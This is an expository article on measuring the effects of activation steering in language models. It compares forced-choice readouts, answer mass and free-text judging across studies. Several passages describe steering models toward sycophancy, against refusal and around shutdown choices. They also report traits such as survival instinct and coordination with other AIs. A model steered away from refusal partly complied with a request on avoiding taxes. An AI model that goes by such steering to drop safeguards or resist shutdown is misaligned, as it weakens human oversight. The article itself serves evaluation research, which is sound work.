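# Measuring coherence and task success in steered language models beyond forced-choice formats

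## What steering does and how its effects are scored

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour without retraining it. A researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text, which shifts the text towards, for example, flattery or refusing requests. The method is easy to apply, but measuring how well it works is harder, because adding the vector can ruin the text as well as bring out the behaviour, and some common scores measure only the behaviour.

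### From activations to a steering vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. At each token position, the model computes a long list of numbers called activations, and each layer in turn adds its own contribution to these numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Changing the activations at a middle layer therefore changes which words the model produces.

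Steering needs a direction that stands for the target behaviour, and the usual way to find one is by contrast. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from questions with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. They made two copies of each question, identical except for the answer letter at the end, ran both through the model, and recorded the activations at the letter's position in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

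$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the copy that shows the behaviour and $h_i^{-}$ is the activation for the copy that does not. Each behaviour had between 290 and 1,000 pairs. Since the two copies differ only in the letter, the subtraction should cancel the topic and wording and leave the behaviour.

Im and Li (2025) justified this recipe in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They showed that the mean of the differences is the single vector that moves negative activations closest to their positive partners, as measured by average squared distance. This holds for the same reason that the mean of a set of numbers minimises the average squared distance to them. The result applies to activations and doesn't guarantee anything about the text the model then generates. Averaging also doesn't remove everything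 unwanted from the vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately drew about 90% of their training examples from a single cluster of topics. A vector from a close variant of the averaging method then pointed largely in the direction of the topic, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that runs to 2.

To apply the vector, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at the chosen layer while the model generates:

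$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes away from it, and α = 0 gives the unsteered baseline. Values of α are not directly comparable across papers because researchers scale the vector differently. Xenos and colleagues, for instance, rescale the vector to length one and then set the strength in proportion to the size of each token's activation, whereas other groups keep the vector's original length.

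### Steering strength and the damage it does

The right strength is rarely obvious in advance, so researchers run a sweep, in which they hold the vector and the prompts fixed, generate replies at a series of values of α, and score each batch. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for each of the 500 concepts in their steering benchmark, *AxBench*. They chose the best strength on half of the test instructions and reported its score on the other half. A sweep can also run over layers. Panickssery and colleagues first swept over layers at α = 1 and α = −1, and found the largest effect around layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model. The operating point is the layer and strength that a researcher finally chooses.

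As α grows, the target behaviour usually becomes more frequent, and at some point the text gets worse. In AxBench, stronger steering steadily lowered the score for how well a reply related to its instruction, whichever steering method Wu and colleagues used. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that text stayed fluent up to about 0.4 of the range of strengths, that fluency collapsed beyond it, and that the target concept appeared most often at about the same point. If this pattern is general, a researcher who picks the strength with the largest effect will often pick one close to where fluency collapses.

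There are two complementary explanations. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that ordinary text keeps a model's activations within a limited region, and that the later layers process activations reliably only near it. A small step along v stays close to the region and a large one leaves it. This is a hypothesis, but the curves derived from it closely fit the paper's measurements. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that when α is very large, the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt. Before it computes the logits, a transformer (the standard design for language models) rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If αv is far larger than everything that came from the prompt, only the direction of v remains after the rescaling, and a few tokens can take most of the probability. With a vector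 for joy and α = 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". The paper also shows, in a simplified model, that the error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of α when α is small, and it reports the same shape in real models. Weak steering therefore increases this error only slightly, which leaves room for a useful middle range.

Steering can damage text in different ways. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added concept vectors to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At low strengths it often reported nothing. At high strengths the concept dominated the reply. With a vector for "vegetables", for example, the model answered that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At even higher strengths the output was often garbled. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues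 (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, steered a small model towards carrots, and it wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes repetitive failures from "explosive" ones, in which the text becomes incoherent and often slips into other languages. Other damage is milder and easier to miss. According to *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), steered text becomes more ambiguous and more contradictory, and offers less evidence for its claims.

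### Forced choice and free text

A forced-choice probe is a question scored only by which of a few listed options the model picks. Panickssery and colleagues gave their steered models 50 new two-option questions per behaviour and averaged the probability of the letter that matched the behaviour. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, the 13-billion-parameter model gave that letter an average probability of 0.45 at α = −1, 0.57 at baseline and 0.83 at α = 1. The appeal of the format is plain. It is fast, it yields an exact number, and nobody has to read anything. (How much probability the permitted letters receive in total, the answer mass, is a separate quantity.)

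The alternative is to let the model write freely, without answer options, and score its replies. Human raters can do this, but a sweep soon produces thousands of replies, so most researchers use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score another model's output by a written rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this practice for comparing chatbots and found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. The study used replies from ordinary chatbots, so it does not show that judges score text damaged by steering equally well.

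A judge also scores only what its rubric covers. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-text answers from 0 to 10, using rubrics that asked only about the target behaviour. They did not score text quality separately, but they had noticed that large multipliers degraded the writing, so they kept α small.

The same vector can have different effects on forced-choice and free-text scores. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector at α = 1 lowered the forced-choice score from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised GPT-4's rating of sycophancy in free text from 0.58 to 1.26. The refusal vector raised the forced-choice score from 0.74 to 0.89 and left the free-text rating at 4.62. Different questions may explain part of the sycophancy result, since Panickssery and colleagues wrote a broader set by hand for the free-text test. Even so, either score alone would mislead a reader about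 what the vector did.

### A running example

An invented case shows how a forced-choice score can go wrong on single replies. Suppose that a researcher steers a model towards impatience, a preference for rewards now over larger rewards later, and asks:

> You can have 50 euros today or 80 euros in a month. Which do you take? (A) 50 euros today. (B) 80 euros in a month. Answer with "A" or "B" only.

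A letter-matching program checks the first word of each steered reply. If that word is "A" or "B", the program records it as the answer. Otherwise, it rejects the reply.

| Reply | Text | Program | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare letter | "A" | Accepts, records A | Chooses the 50 euros |
| Worded answer | "I would take the 50 euros today, because I could use the money now." | Rejects | Chooses the 50 euros |
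| Refusal | "I have no use for money, so I would rather not pick either one." | Rejects | Makes sense, declines to choose |
| Loop | "A today today A today today A today today" | Accepts, records A | Broken text |

The program accepts the bare letter and the loop, and rejects the two replies that contain a sensible sentence. If the researcher drops the rejected replies, the impatience score is 100%, because both accepted replies begin with "A". If rejections count as failures, the score is 50%. A human reader also finds that two of the four replies choose the 50 euros, but the reader and the program have counted different replies.

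A stricter program that accepts only single-letter replies would reject the loop, but it would still reject the worded answer. If the researcher stops generation after one token, as is common with this format, even the stricter program would accept the loop, because the truncated loop is identical to the bare letter.

Experiments have produced similarly odd replies. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated yes-or-no questions while injecting concepts, and at high strengths the model gave incoherent answers that were neither yes nor no. Macocco and colleagues asked an unsteered model to tell a secret, and it replied that it had no secrets to share. That reply is sensible, but they report that refusals of this kind scored low on following instructions.

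### Five properties of a reply

We need five terms to describe how the four replies differ. The terms are easiest to tell apart on a free-text prompt, such as "Suggest one way to spend less on food, and say why it works."

*Fluency* is whether the language is well formed, regardless of the prompt. *Coherence* is whether the parts of a reply make sense together. The reply "Cook at home. Restaurant meals cost more than their ingredients, so you keep the difference" is both fluent and coherent. If "more" is changed to "less", the reply is still fluent but no longer coherent, because the reason contradicts the advice.

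*Relevance* is whether the reply addresses the prompt. "A bicycle is steadier at speed, so beginners should not ride too slowly" is as coherent as the first cooking reply, but it has nothing to do with food.

*Task success* is whether the reply does what the prompt asked, judged separately from the target behaviour. The reply "Food has become expensive, and many families worry about the weekly shop" is relevant but fails because it makes no suggestion. The first cooking reply succeeds because it makes a suggestion and gives a reason.

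The *target behaviour* is the trait, concept or disposition that the steering is meant to change, here impatience. The answers "Buy food that expires tonight, because shops mark it down and you save money today" and "Buy rice by the sack, because the lower price per kilo adds up over a year" both do the task, but only the first leans towards the immediate reward. An answer can also be impatient and fail the task, such as "Spend it all now, why wait?"

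A text can meet a later term in this list without meeting the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues give "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" as an example of a failed restaurant review. Its words are on topic, but it is neither fluent nor coherent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also found that declines in fluency or knowledge did not predict how much coherence a model lost under steering.

Published rubrics define fluency and coherence differently. The fluency rubric in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) disregards the prompt, as the definition above does, but gives zero to incoherent text as well as ungrammatical or looping text. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) counts grammatical readability as part of coherence. Xu and colleagues use one term, utility, for text that is coherent, relevant and in the requested format. A "fluency" score from one paper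 may therefore measure much the same thing as a "coherence" score from another.

By the definitions used here, the loop is neither fluent nor coherent, regardless of its first letter. The refusal is fluent, coherent and relevant, but it fails because the task was to choose. The worded answer makes a choice, but not in the requested form, so whether it succeeds depends on whether giving a single letter was part of the task or only made the answer easier for a program to read.

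## What a forced-choice probe measures and where it fails

Researchers score a model's response to a question like the one about the 50 euros in several ways. Some scores ignore every token except the listed options, so they become unreliable once steering makes the model stop answering with letters.

### Four readouts

The simplest readout is the *logit difference*. If $z_+$ is the logit of the option that matches the target behaviour and $z_-$ is the logit of the other option, then

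$$d = z_+ - z_-$$

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) scored steering this way on 40 sets of questions. They plotted the average difference against the steering strength, fitted a straight line, and used its slope to measure how steerable a behaviour was. They preferred logits to probabilities because logits probably change more linearly with the activations.

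The *renormalised probability* treats the listed options as if nothing else could come next:

$$\pi = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+}+e^{z_-}} = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two options. Their shared denominator, a sum over the whole vocabulary, cancels. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used this score for seven behaviours. The score carries the same information as the logit difference, and rises whenever it does, because $d = \ln(p_+/p_-)$. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this relation for any number of options. Neither the score nor the logit difference depends on the two options' combined probability.

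For both scores, the researcher has to decide which tokens count as "A". Many vocabularies have one token for the bare letter and another for the letter with a space in front. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds the probabilities of such variants. So an option with two variants at 0.25 each beats an option with a single variant at 0.40, although always choosing the most likely token would produce the second option.

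A third readout drops the letters and scores the text of each option, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens in order:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the option text. This *option-text likelihood* also works when the prompt doesn't list the options, but it penalizes longer options because every extra token shrinks the product. Suppose one option has three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and another has six with 0.6 each. The short option scores 0.125 and the long one 0.047, although each token of the long one is more likely. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists the usual corrections. A researcher can divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens or bytes, or subtract the log-likelihood of the same text after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". The subtraction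 also helps with unusual wording. *OLMES* (2024) gives the example of "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "Bathtub" whatever the question. The subtraction should suit steered models too, because a vector for impatience may make "today" more likely after any prompt.

Finally, a researcher can let the model write and have a program *parse a letter* from the text. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the program takes the first character of the first non-empty line if it is a valid option letter. If not, it searches the lines from the bottom up for a letter standing alone, and if that fails, it falls back on the first character. This readout uses text the model produced, but the rule can misread it. Applied literally, it would record "A patient person would wait for the 80 euros" as option A. In a ten-option question (A to J), any reply beginning with the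 word "I" would count as option I. Stricter rules avoid such mistakes but reject more answers given in words.

### Why researchers use them

Except for the parsed letter, these readouts need no generated text, and single letters need only one pass through the model. This matters because steering requires many trials. To choose a layer, Raj first tried every layer of each model at two strengths, which is 64 settings for a 32-layer model. With 300 validation questions for sycophancy, that makes 19,200 readings before the finer search over nine layers and nine strengths. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, needed 110 steered runs per behaviour and model for a full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths. In free text, each reading would require generating a reply of perhaps several hundred tokens and then calling a judge.

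The probability-based readouts are also exact and don't depend on a judge. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) relied mainly on free text and an LLM judge to evaluate a steering method, so it added a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as a cross-check. On both models, the method ranked second among those compared.

Probabilities also show shifts that are too small to change the answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains that accuracy scores each question 0 or 1, so during training a model's score on a question doesn't improve until the right answer becomes more probable than the others. Scoring only the chosen answer would likewise miss the effect of a steering vector that raises an option's probability from 0.10 to 0.40 if another option remains more probable.

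In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards myopia (impatience) and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that, as a farsighted individual, it would prefer the latter option, so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a next-token probability of 0.39, so another random draw could have produced the opposite reply. Without steering, "latter" had 0.31, "wait" had 0.14, and "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens. Anyone who reads only one sampled reply per prompt will miss effects of this kind.

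### How the score can rise while the letters disappear

The weakness of the first two readouts lies in what cancels out of them. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, defined the missing quantity, answer mass, as the sum of the probabilities of all the permitted answers in the set L:

$$M = \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x)$$

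Suppose that the model in the running example has these probabilities for its first token before and after steering, where A is the 50 euros today:

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| p(B) | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Answer mass | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| Renormalised probability of A | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Logit difference, A minus B | 0.69 | 1.79 |

Steering made the model more impatient by either forced-choice score, even though it cut the probability of "A" to a hundredth of its unsteered value. About 900 of 1,000 unsteered replies would open with "A" or "B", compared with about seven of 1,000 steered replies. Six of those seven would open with "A", which is where the 0.86 comes from.

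Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when the missing mass could matter. They were concerned with synonyms, such as a model that writes "bathtub" when the option says "whirlpool bath", but the reasoning carries over to worded answers. The probability outside the options cannot change which option wins as long as it is smaller than the winner's lead:

$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most likely options. The unsteered model passes, since 0.10 is less than 0.30. Even if every reply without a letter chose the 80 euros, B would reach only 0.40 against 0.60. The steered model fails by a wide margin, since 0.993 is far more than 0.005. Put as a range, and assuming that a reply that opens with a letter means it, between 60% and 70% of unsteered replies choose the 50 euros. For the steered model the range runs from 0.6% to 99.9%, so the probe has established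 almost nothing about its impatience.

Low mass also doesn't show what the model writes instead. When the mass is 0.007, the remaining 0.993 might be mostly on the token "I", which would start the sensible sentence "I would take the 50 euros today", but it could equally be on a token that starts a loop. High mass proves little about the text either, since the loop in the running example also begins with "A".

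A researcher would ideally measure the total probability of all the replies that choose the 50 euros, whether with a letter or a sentence. Yu and colleagues define an answer's mass in this wider sense, as the combined probability of every continuation that gives the answer. Nobody can add up all those continuations, so they estimate the total by sampling replies and counting how many give each answer. This requires generating text and interpreting it, and forced choice was attractive because it avoided that work.

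A less demanding precaution is to report the mass, or the plain probability of the matching option, next to the renormalised score. The study of depression ratings uses the mass to measure how fully the model complied with the format. In the example, anyone who saw p(A) fall from 0.60 to 0.006 would notice a problem. On its own, though, the plain probability misleads in the other direction, because the fall suggests that the model has lost its impatience when it may only have stopped answering with letters.

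Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the answer options in the prompt and adding even one solved example greatly increased the probability mass on those options. When a model trained to follow instructions was given two examples, the missing mass could have affected its choice in at most 5% of cases. But for two models without such training, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, showing the options raised the mass and substantially lowered accuracy. Mass measures whether a model has adopted the answer format, which does not guarantee that it chooses well.

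### A guard on answer mass

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) makes answer mass a condition for steering. Davaripour gave a small model invented scenarios in which somebody shuts down a computer process, sometimes the model itself. The model chose between STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. The letters A and B labeled the choices, and each scenario appeared in both orders.

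A classifier first estimates from the model's activations whether the prompt concerns a shutdown. If the estimate is at least 0.45 and the model's answer is KEEP, the program tries five steering strengths from weakest to strongest. It accepts the first one that changes the answer to STOP, lowers the probability of KEEP, and leaves enough total probability on the answer letters. That total, which counts each letter with and without a leading space, must be at least 0.5 and no more than 0.02 below its unsteered value. If no strength qualifies, the program keeps the unsteered answer.

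This guard would reject the steered model in the table above on both counts, since its mass is below 0.5 and has fallen by 0.893. It therefore stops a change of preference from counting when the probability has merely moved to unrelated tokens, as Davaripour intended.

The guarded procedure changed very few answers. It switched 2 of 39 in validation and 2 of 84 in the final test, counting only prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged and where the model preferred KEEP. It changed no answers on control tasks unrelated to shutdown. All four switches occurred with the options in one order, in scenarios where the model already preferred STOP in the other order. They made the model's answers more consistent, but they are weak evidence that its attitude to shutdown changed.

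The inequality above also shows a gap in the guard. The program accepts the weakest strength that tips the preference, so STOP probably wins by a narrow margin, and a modest amount of probability outside the two letters could exceed that margin. Only written replies would settle the question, and the experiment reads next-token probabilities without generating replies.

### The first token and the written answer

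Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a first-token score disagrees with what the model goes on to write. They tested six unsteered chat models on 414 survey questions about public issues, and shuffled the options ten times. They compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written reply. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies identified the written choice with 99% accuracy.

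The answer letter ranked highest at the first token differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. This is partly because chat models often begin with a word such as "Sure", which leaves the letters only a small part of the probability at the first position. Their ranking then poorly predicts the answer that comes later. Refusals also contribute, since the small Llama model declined about half of the survey questions but a first-token score still assigns it an opinion on them.

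The mismatch also appeared on questions with right answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the small Llama model's first-token choice differed from its written answer 51.4% of the time. Its written answers were correct 41.0% of the time, and its first-token choices 34.9%. On the survey questions, stricter instructions usually reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it, and including an example in the prompt could make it worse. When the example contained the line "Answer: C", the largest Llama model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

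In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) read the second or third token instead of the first, because Llama 2 models opened with a space and Gemma 7B usually opened with "Answer:". This made the choices slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. For the models with high mismatch rates, the written answer was also more stable when the researchers shuffled the options or introduced typing errors. For Mistral 7B, which usually started with a letter and had a mismatch rate of 10.2%, the two methods were about equally stable.

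These percentages are for models from 2023 and early 2024, and even then they were much lower for models that followed instructions well. They still matter for steering. Much of the early steering research, including the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, Im and Li, and Pres and colleagues, used Llama 2 7B Chat, which had one of the highest mismatch rates. A steering vector can also make a model follow instructions less reliably, which would bring the mismatch back in a model that had shown little of it.

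Steering researchers often avoid the "Sure" problem by writing the start of the answer themselves. Hundia and colleagues end each prompt with "Answer: (", so a letter naturally comes next. This probably keeps the probability mass on the answer letters high. But the score then shows which letter the model gives when it has hardly any other way to continue, and users won't start the steered model's answers with an opening bracket.

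The vector may also act partly on the letter itself. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that the matching option was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options. The steered models still moved more easily towards one letter, and which letter depended on the behaviour. They also tended to move more easily towards "Yes", which control questions can help to detect. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on close to half of the questions. An average over balanced questions can suggest that steering works even when much of the measured effect comes from a bias towards a particular letter or word.

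### Do the effects carry over to free text?

Most people who steer a model want to change what it writes. Yet *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes that researchers evaluate steering mainly with multiple-choice questions and have studied its effect on open-ended text much less. The studies that compare the two formats disagree, partly because they compare different things.

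Pres and colleagues gave an early example of a steered model answering differently when the answer options were removed. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to its programming that made it speak more formally. When the prompt included the options "Yes, I authorize this change" and "No, I don't authorize this change", the model chose yes. Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

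That example uses a single prompt, but they also ran a broader test with 50 open-ended questions. For each question, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite, and they measured the probability the steered model assigned to each. Good steering should raise the first probability and lower the second. The corrigibility vector had small and erratic effects. The myopia vector made both kinds of continuation less likely, and the myopic ones gained on the farsighted ones only because their probability fell less. This is the answer-mass problem again, with whole sentences instead of letters. One weakness of the test is that Llama 2 might never write either of GPT-4's continuations itself.

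Raj's November 2026 study is larger and stricter. It covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, each steered in both directions, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the layer by the renormalised two-option score, then chose the strength that moved this score most within a capability budget. The budget allowed a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy on each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending to a description). A strength qualified only if the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for each benchmark stayed within the budget. Raj then froze these operating points and tested them on new questions, with no second attempt for any that failed.

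The behavioural effects held up on new forced-choice questions, with an average gain of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection. General ability was harder to preserve. With the 1-point budget, only 24 combinations had a usable strength above zero, and 9 of these (37.5%) kept both the behavioural gain and the benchmark scores on new questions. With 3 points, 40 of 55 did (72.7%), and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did (76.8%). Some of the failures at 1 point may be due more to the cautious confidence intervals than to real damage.

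Raj next took the operating points from the 3-point budget and let the models write. For each of three behaviours there were 24 prompts, and an LLM judge that did not know which replies came from a steered model scored them from 0 to 4 for the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
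| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as the forced-choice score predicted. Refusal fell when Raj steered against it but did not rise when he steered towards it. Hallucination rose in both directions, which looks more like general disturbance than control. Nobody compared the judge's scores with human ratings, so small differences, such as 2.62 versus 2.51, are weak evidence. A noisy judge is less likely to explain why hallucination did not fall when Raj steered against it.

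In the same study, Raj also applied the frozen hallucination vectors to 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which had not been used to build or tune them. The score moved in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. The vectors therefore worked on unfamiliar questions when the model was given options, but their effect had no consistent direction when the model had to write its own answer. The change of format is the most likely reason, although the free-text prompts differed in other ways too.

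Some free-text replies also reached the 4,096-token limit without ending, a kind of damage that a two-option score cannot measure. Raj excluded each such reply and its two counterparts for the same prompt, which removed 12 of the 288 sets. All 12 involved Llama 3.1, seven from steering against refusal (29% of that model's prompts in that condition) and five from steering towards hallucination. The scores in the table therefore leave out some of the worst-damaged replies.

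The capability budget has a related limitation, because all three of its benchmarks are multiple-choice and so share the format of the behavioural score. Raj found losses on measures that don't use this format. The models' perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly they predict it, rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, fell by about 10 percentage points, though with only 64 problems most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. A model can stay within a 3-point budget on multiple-choice questions and still lose more than 3 points when it has to write out a solution.

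Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that steering Llama 3.1 8B can move a forced-choice readout and the model's behaviour in opposite directions. Their readout was the probability of "YES" minus that of "NO" when they asked the model whether the assistant in a transcript had been, for example, sycophantic. They compared it with a judge's score for text that the model wrote under the same steering. Outside the training data, the readout often moved while the judged behaviour barely changed. For sycophancy, one vector at strength 1 lowered the readout below its unsteered level but raised the judge's score from about 1 to more than 9 out of 10. However, the readout measures how the model judges another assistant's conduct, and a model may well become more sycophantic without becoming better at noticing sycophancy.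 The result counts against using such a readout as a stand-in for behaviour, but has less bearing on probes in which the model makes its own choice.

The best evidence that forced-choice results transfer to free text comes from Im and Li, who compared four ways of computing a steering vector for seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. In the forced-choice format, the average difference between paired activations performed best for all seven. In free text scored by GPT-4, it came first for four behaviours and second for the other three, behind a vector taken from a trained classifier. Choosing a method by forced choice alone would therefore have worked reasonably well.

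The agreement between formats is limited because Im and Li computed new vectors for the free-text test, from pairs in which a written answer followed the question. Their result shows that a method that works well in one format tends to work well in the other, but not whether the same vector works in both. The ranking also sometimes changed between formats. For survival instinct, the classifier's vector was the worst of the four in the forced-choice test and the best in the free-text test.

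The size of the effect did not carry over from forced choice to free text at all. The table shows results for the average-difference method. The forced-choice column gives the difference, in percentage points, in the average probability of the matching letter between steering towards the behaviour and steering against it. The free-text column gives the corresponding difference in GPT-4's rating on a scale from 1 to 10.

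| Behaviour | Forced-choice gap | Free-text gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64.3 | 0.40 |
| Corrigibility | 61.4 | 2.28 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 55.0 | 0.22 |
| Self-awareness | 50.4 | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 39.6 | 0.89 |
| Wealth seeking | 35.6 | 0.44 |
| One-box tendency (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 33.2 | 2.66 |

The behaviour with the smallest gap in forced choice has the largest in free text, and refusal, which has the largest gap in forced choice, has the second smallest in free text. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.5, which with only seven behaviours is compatible with no relation. The forced-choice results therefore could not have been used to predict the free-text results, although the columns are not strictly comparable, because Im and Li tuned the strength separately for the forced-choice test and used strengths of 1 and −1 for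 free text.

Hundia and colleagues found a shortcut for choosing layers that works in both formats. For each layer, they measured how far apart the activations for the two kinds of training example lay along the steering direction, relative to their spread. They then steered only at the three layers with the clearest separation. With answer options, this recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from a full sweep. With vectors built from written replies and tested on written replies, it recovered between 90% and 100%, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector. Predicting whether steering would succeed on an individual example worked with answer options for the behaviours whose examples separated well, but gave inconsistent results in free text.

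### What could explain the difference

One possible explanation is that the vector usually comes from activations at an answer letter, where the model has just chosen one of two listed statements. The resulting direction may have more to do with endorsing a listed statement than with composing one. Im and Li, and Hundia and colleagues, rebuilt their vectors from written answers before testing free text, and their results are more encouraging. Raj's sycophancy result shows that rebuilding isn't always necessary.

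The answer options also make the target behaviour easier to elicit. When the prompt contains "Yes, I authorize this change", the model only has to rank it above the alternative, but in free text it has to generate the authorisation itself, and Llama 2's training makes stock phrases about being just an AI more likely. Sycophancy may transfer well to free text because the user's message already states the opinion to agree with, much as an answer option would.

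A forced-choice probe also tests only a single token, whereas in free text the steering effect has to last for the whole answer. In one of Raj's examples, chosen for its contrast, a model steered against refusal was asked how to avoid paying taxes. It began by saying that it could not provide information on that, then listed four ways to reduce a tax bill. A probe that offers only "refuse" and "comply" cannot record a reply that does both.

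The steering strength may also be wrong for the task. Raj picked each strength by its effect on the two-option score, and the same strength need not be best for generated text. This could explain why steering towards refusal had no effect, but it less naturally explains hallucination, which rose with steering in both directions.

Yu and colleagues propose a more radical account, in which many steering vectors strengthen whichever answer the model already favours rather than representing a concept such as correctness. They built a vector to favour correct answers in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, but it favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. If vectors for refusal or hallucination work the same way, removing the answer options could change which answer the model initially favours, and so shrink or reverse the same vector's effect. Their evidence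 comes from questions about facts, social bias and safety, so extending the account to free-text behaviour is a guess.

The existing studies cannot separate these explanations because they change several things at once. Im and Li changed the vectors along with the format, and Raj changed the prompts and the scoring. A cleaner experiment would keep the vector, layer, strength and questions fixed, remove only the list of options, and sample many replies to each question. If the effect vanished, the researcher could rebuild the vector from written answers and repeat the test, then try other strengths. Pres and colleagues made the first comparison, with and without the options, but report it for only one prompt.

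## Off-format replies and incoherent replies

A program that looks for an answer letter can reject both sensible answers written in words and garbled text. A fall in the *parse rate*, the share of replies from which a program can read an answer in the required form, can therefore come from either kind of reply.

### Two failures and their combinations

An *off-format reply* doesn't follow the answer format that the prompt requires, such as a single letter, a particular opening word, or a valid JSON object, regardless of the reply's quality. A reply is *incoherent* if a reader can't follow it or its parts don't fit together. Factual errors, clumsy grammar, refusing to answer and missing the question don't by themselves make a reply incoherent.

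Whether a reply is off-format depends on a rule the researcher chose, and another rule could reverse the verdict on the same text. Coherence doesn't depend on that rule, so a reply can be off-format, incoherent or both. The table uses the question about the 50 euros and the program that checks only the first word.

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| **In format** | "A" | "A today today A today today A today" |
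| **Off format** | "I would take the 50 euros today, because I could use the money now." | "Today the month euros of today the the" |

Suppose two steering strengths both give a parse rate of 60%. The replies that fail to parse are answers written out in words at the weaker strength and strings of unrelated words at the stronger one. The researcher needs a better way to read the first kind, but needs to steer less to avoid the second.

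A very strict answer format makes coherence impossible to assess. A bare letter counts as coherent only because it has no parts that could conflict. If the program accepts only bare letters, no reply can be classed as correctly formatted but incoherent, however badly steering has damaged the model. A prompt that asks for a letter followed by a one-sentence explanation avoids this problem, because the program can still check the letter and a judge can assess whether the explanation is coherent.

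### Coherent replies in the wrong form

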